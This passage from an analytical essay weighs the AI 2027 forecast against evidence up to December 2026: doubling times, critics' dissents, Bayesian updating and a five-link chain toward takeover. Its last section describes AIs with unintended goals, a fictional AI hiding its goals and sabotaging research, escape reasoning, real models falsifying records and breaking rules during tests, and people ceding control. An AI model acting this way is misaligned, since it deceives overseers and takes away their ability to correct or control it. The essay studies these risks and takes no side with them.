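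He also warns that small changes in an exponential trend can move a date a long way. For example, Kokotajlo estimated in August that an Automated Coder would need a coding uplift of about 20. Starting from his uplift of 2, the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to double just over four times. If each doubling takes five months, that happens in May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months gives November 2027, and one of seven months gives February 2029. Nobody can measure the doubling time precisely enough to choose between these dates.

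*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed dissent, and followed an earlier article that largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli now thinks that computing power for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's labour does. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips. In one model, doubling the usual growth of this computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

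Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers anything like seven times as fast, the figure in the earlier article. If it did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but accepts that the total speed-up from AI must be larger because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

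Google's recovery is another reason for doubt. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in public tests, although Tadepalli had assumed its internal models were weaker than theirs. Catching up should have been hard if a company's progress depended mainly on the AI it already had.

Naam objects to the measurements behind the forecasts. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, AI may pass every coding test well before it can run a research project.

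### How much should a correct early prediction count?

A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that it was less likely under rival theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario's early claims had a 60% chance of coming true if its view of AI is right, and a 40% chance if a more cautious view is right. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. A reader who gave the scenario's view a 20% chance starts with odds of 1 to 4. If the claims come true, multiplying by 1.5 raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

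Raising the same reader from 20% to 50% would take a ratio of 4. Ten correct claims with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the reader to 94% if the claims were independent. But claims about chips, electricity and spending on data centres all follow from one trend. If all ten do, the reader should stay near 27%, the same as after one claim.

Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts that the ratio has been close to 1 so far. He contrasted an "explosive" view, like the scenario's, with an "it's-complicated" view, and wrote that their predictions do not diverge until "strong AGI" exists. Lifland replied that, if so, no evidence could separate the two views before then, yet Newman's article tried to find some. Lifland expected plenty of evidence, but worried that people would ignore it because none of it would be conclusive. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to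 say the views do not diverge "much" until then.

One of Newman's readers said *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most office work. The reader objected that the first can come true without the second, because jobs include a lot of tedious, awkward work that AI shows no sign of mastering.

The best-known rival view is "AI as normal technology", from an essay of that name by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Newman summarised it in three claims: success on benchmarks and coding will be hard to repeat in messier settings, organisations will adopt even useful AI slowly, and AI will not become radically superhuman, because the world is often too complex for pure intelligence to replace trial and error. The two camps have since written a joint article about where they agree.

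Some results do help distinguish these views, but they are mixed. Agents often fail at everyday tasks and are weak at open-ended research, as the normal-technology view would suggest. Anthropic's acceleration fits the scenario better, if AI caused it. None of this settles whether AI can replace trial and error, since Anthropic's researchers still run experiments and need chips to run them.

One of the scenario's main assumptions, that time horizons would double faster and faster, came from a conceptual argument rather than past data. The scenario's first forecasting model gave this a 45% weight. Lifland reasoned that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. He also thought that moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks would take fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five. He told AXRP that past measurements hardly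 affected his belief that growth would eventually speed up. A horizon close to the forecast in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of when the steep part of the curve will begin.

Accuracy about technology may also be a poor guide to accuracy about politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly held up, but most of the political and cultural claims failed. Kokotajlo foresaw models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and a largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China merges its AI companies. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

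The later stages depend increasingly on questions that can't be answered by extending trends, such as whether the United States and China negotiate and whether job losses cause a backlash. The pattern is less clear than Nardo suggests, because forecasters also missed badly on some technical questions, including the speed of AI research. Still, a good record on chips and benchmarks gives little reason to trust a forecast of what a president will do.

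### From automated research to takeover

The later stages depend on five links, and the early results give much more evidence about some of them than others. The ratings here are new judgements as of 5 December 2026.

| Link | Most relevant early results | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Time horizons, METR's assessment of Anthropic | Substantial, but disputed |
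| Progress runs away | One measured acceleration | Weak |
| The AIs have goals that their developers did not intend | Cheating and attacks during tests | Moderate for bad behaviour, weak for lasting goals |
| The AIs hide those goals | Altered records, false reports | Weak |
| The AIs take control | Government reactions, rivalry between companies | Very weak |

**Automated research.** Automating research requires both coding and research taste, and research taste is the harder part. Almost nobody had publicly measured it when Lifland spoke to AXRP in early 2026. By August, preliminary results from P-Zero Research showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts at research taste on tasks with answers that the testers could check. This is some evidence for the scenario's timing, but those tasks differ from choosing a research direction that will take months to produce results.

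Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Runaway acceleration happens only if the first effect is stronger. Suppose that making algorithms ten times as efficient requires 100 times as much accumulated research. If the improved AI can do 1,000 times as much research, the next tenfold improvement takes a tenth as long, and progress keeps speeding up. If it can do only ten times as much, the next one takes ten times as long, and progress slows down.

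In the project's model, a tenfold improvement in efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M but requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress runs away if M is greater than β. The forecasters estimate M partly from surveys about how much better top researchers are than typical ones, and β from the history of AI since the 2010s. A doubling of Anthropic's speed does not show which is larger, because research could still run into diminishing returns after one doubling.

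Even if AI research begins to accelerate itself, other fields might not advance as quickly. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate its own development. They doubt that this will produce superhuman ability in fields where data are slow to collect. METR did not study that question.

**Unintended goals.** The AIs in the story come to value power, resources and other broadly useful things for their own sake. Lifland's 10–20% estimate covers only those goals, not bad goals in general. The team had no numerical model for this part. It listed possible goals, argued about them at a whiteboard and chose one. Lifland said he was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. The attacks by agents in 2026 show that models will break rules to finish a task, but not that they have goals that last beyond it.

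**Concealment.** In the story, Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and sabotages research so that its successor will share its goals. Lifland argues that escaping would be a mistake for such an AI, because a few companies own most of the world's chips and an escaped AI would fall behind the ones that stayed. Real models have falsified records, but mostly to get a better score on their current task. The leading American companies are closer in capability than the story predicted, which leaves each less time with a powerful secret model. Lifland thinks this would change the story, but he isn't sure whether it would make hiding or escaping more attractive.

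In the takeover stage, the AIs gain control mainly because people give it to them. Their advice is so good that companies and governments come to rely on it, and competition with China makes hesitating risky. People already delegate a great deal of coding to agents, but letting AI run a government would be a much bigger step. Nothing that has happened by December 2026 tests whether officials would take that step, or whether they could take control back.

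A chain of uncertain links is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the five links has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 60% each, the chance is 8%. Using Lifland's 10–20% for the story's particular goals and 80% for each of the other four links, the whole chain has a 4–8% chance.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links can also make a takeover look too unlikely. Four to eight per cent would be the chance of this version of the story only, and AIs with different unwanted goals might also take over. The links also affect one another. According to Lifland's argument about returns to research, early automation makes a fast runaway more likely, so a forecaster who estimates each link separately will tend to underestimate the total.

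The early results can raise the probability of the whole chain only so much, because every link has to hold. If each of the five links has a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has an 8% chance. Certainty that AI will automate research would raise that to 13%.
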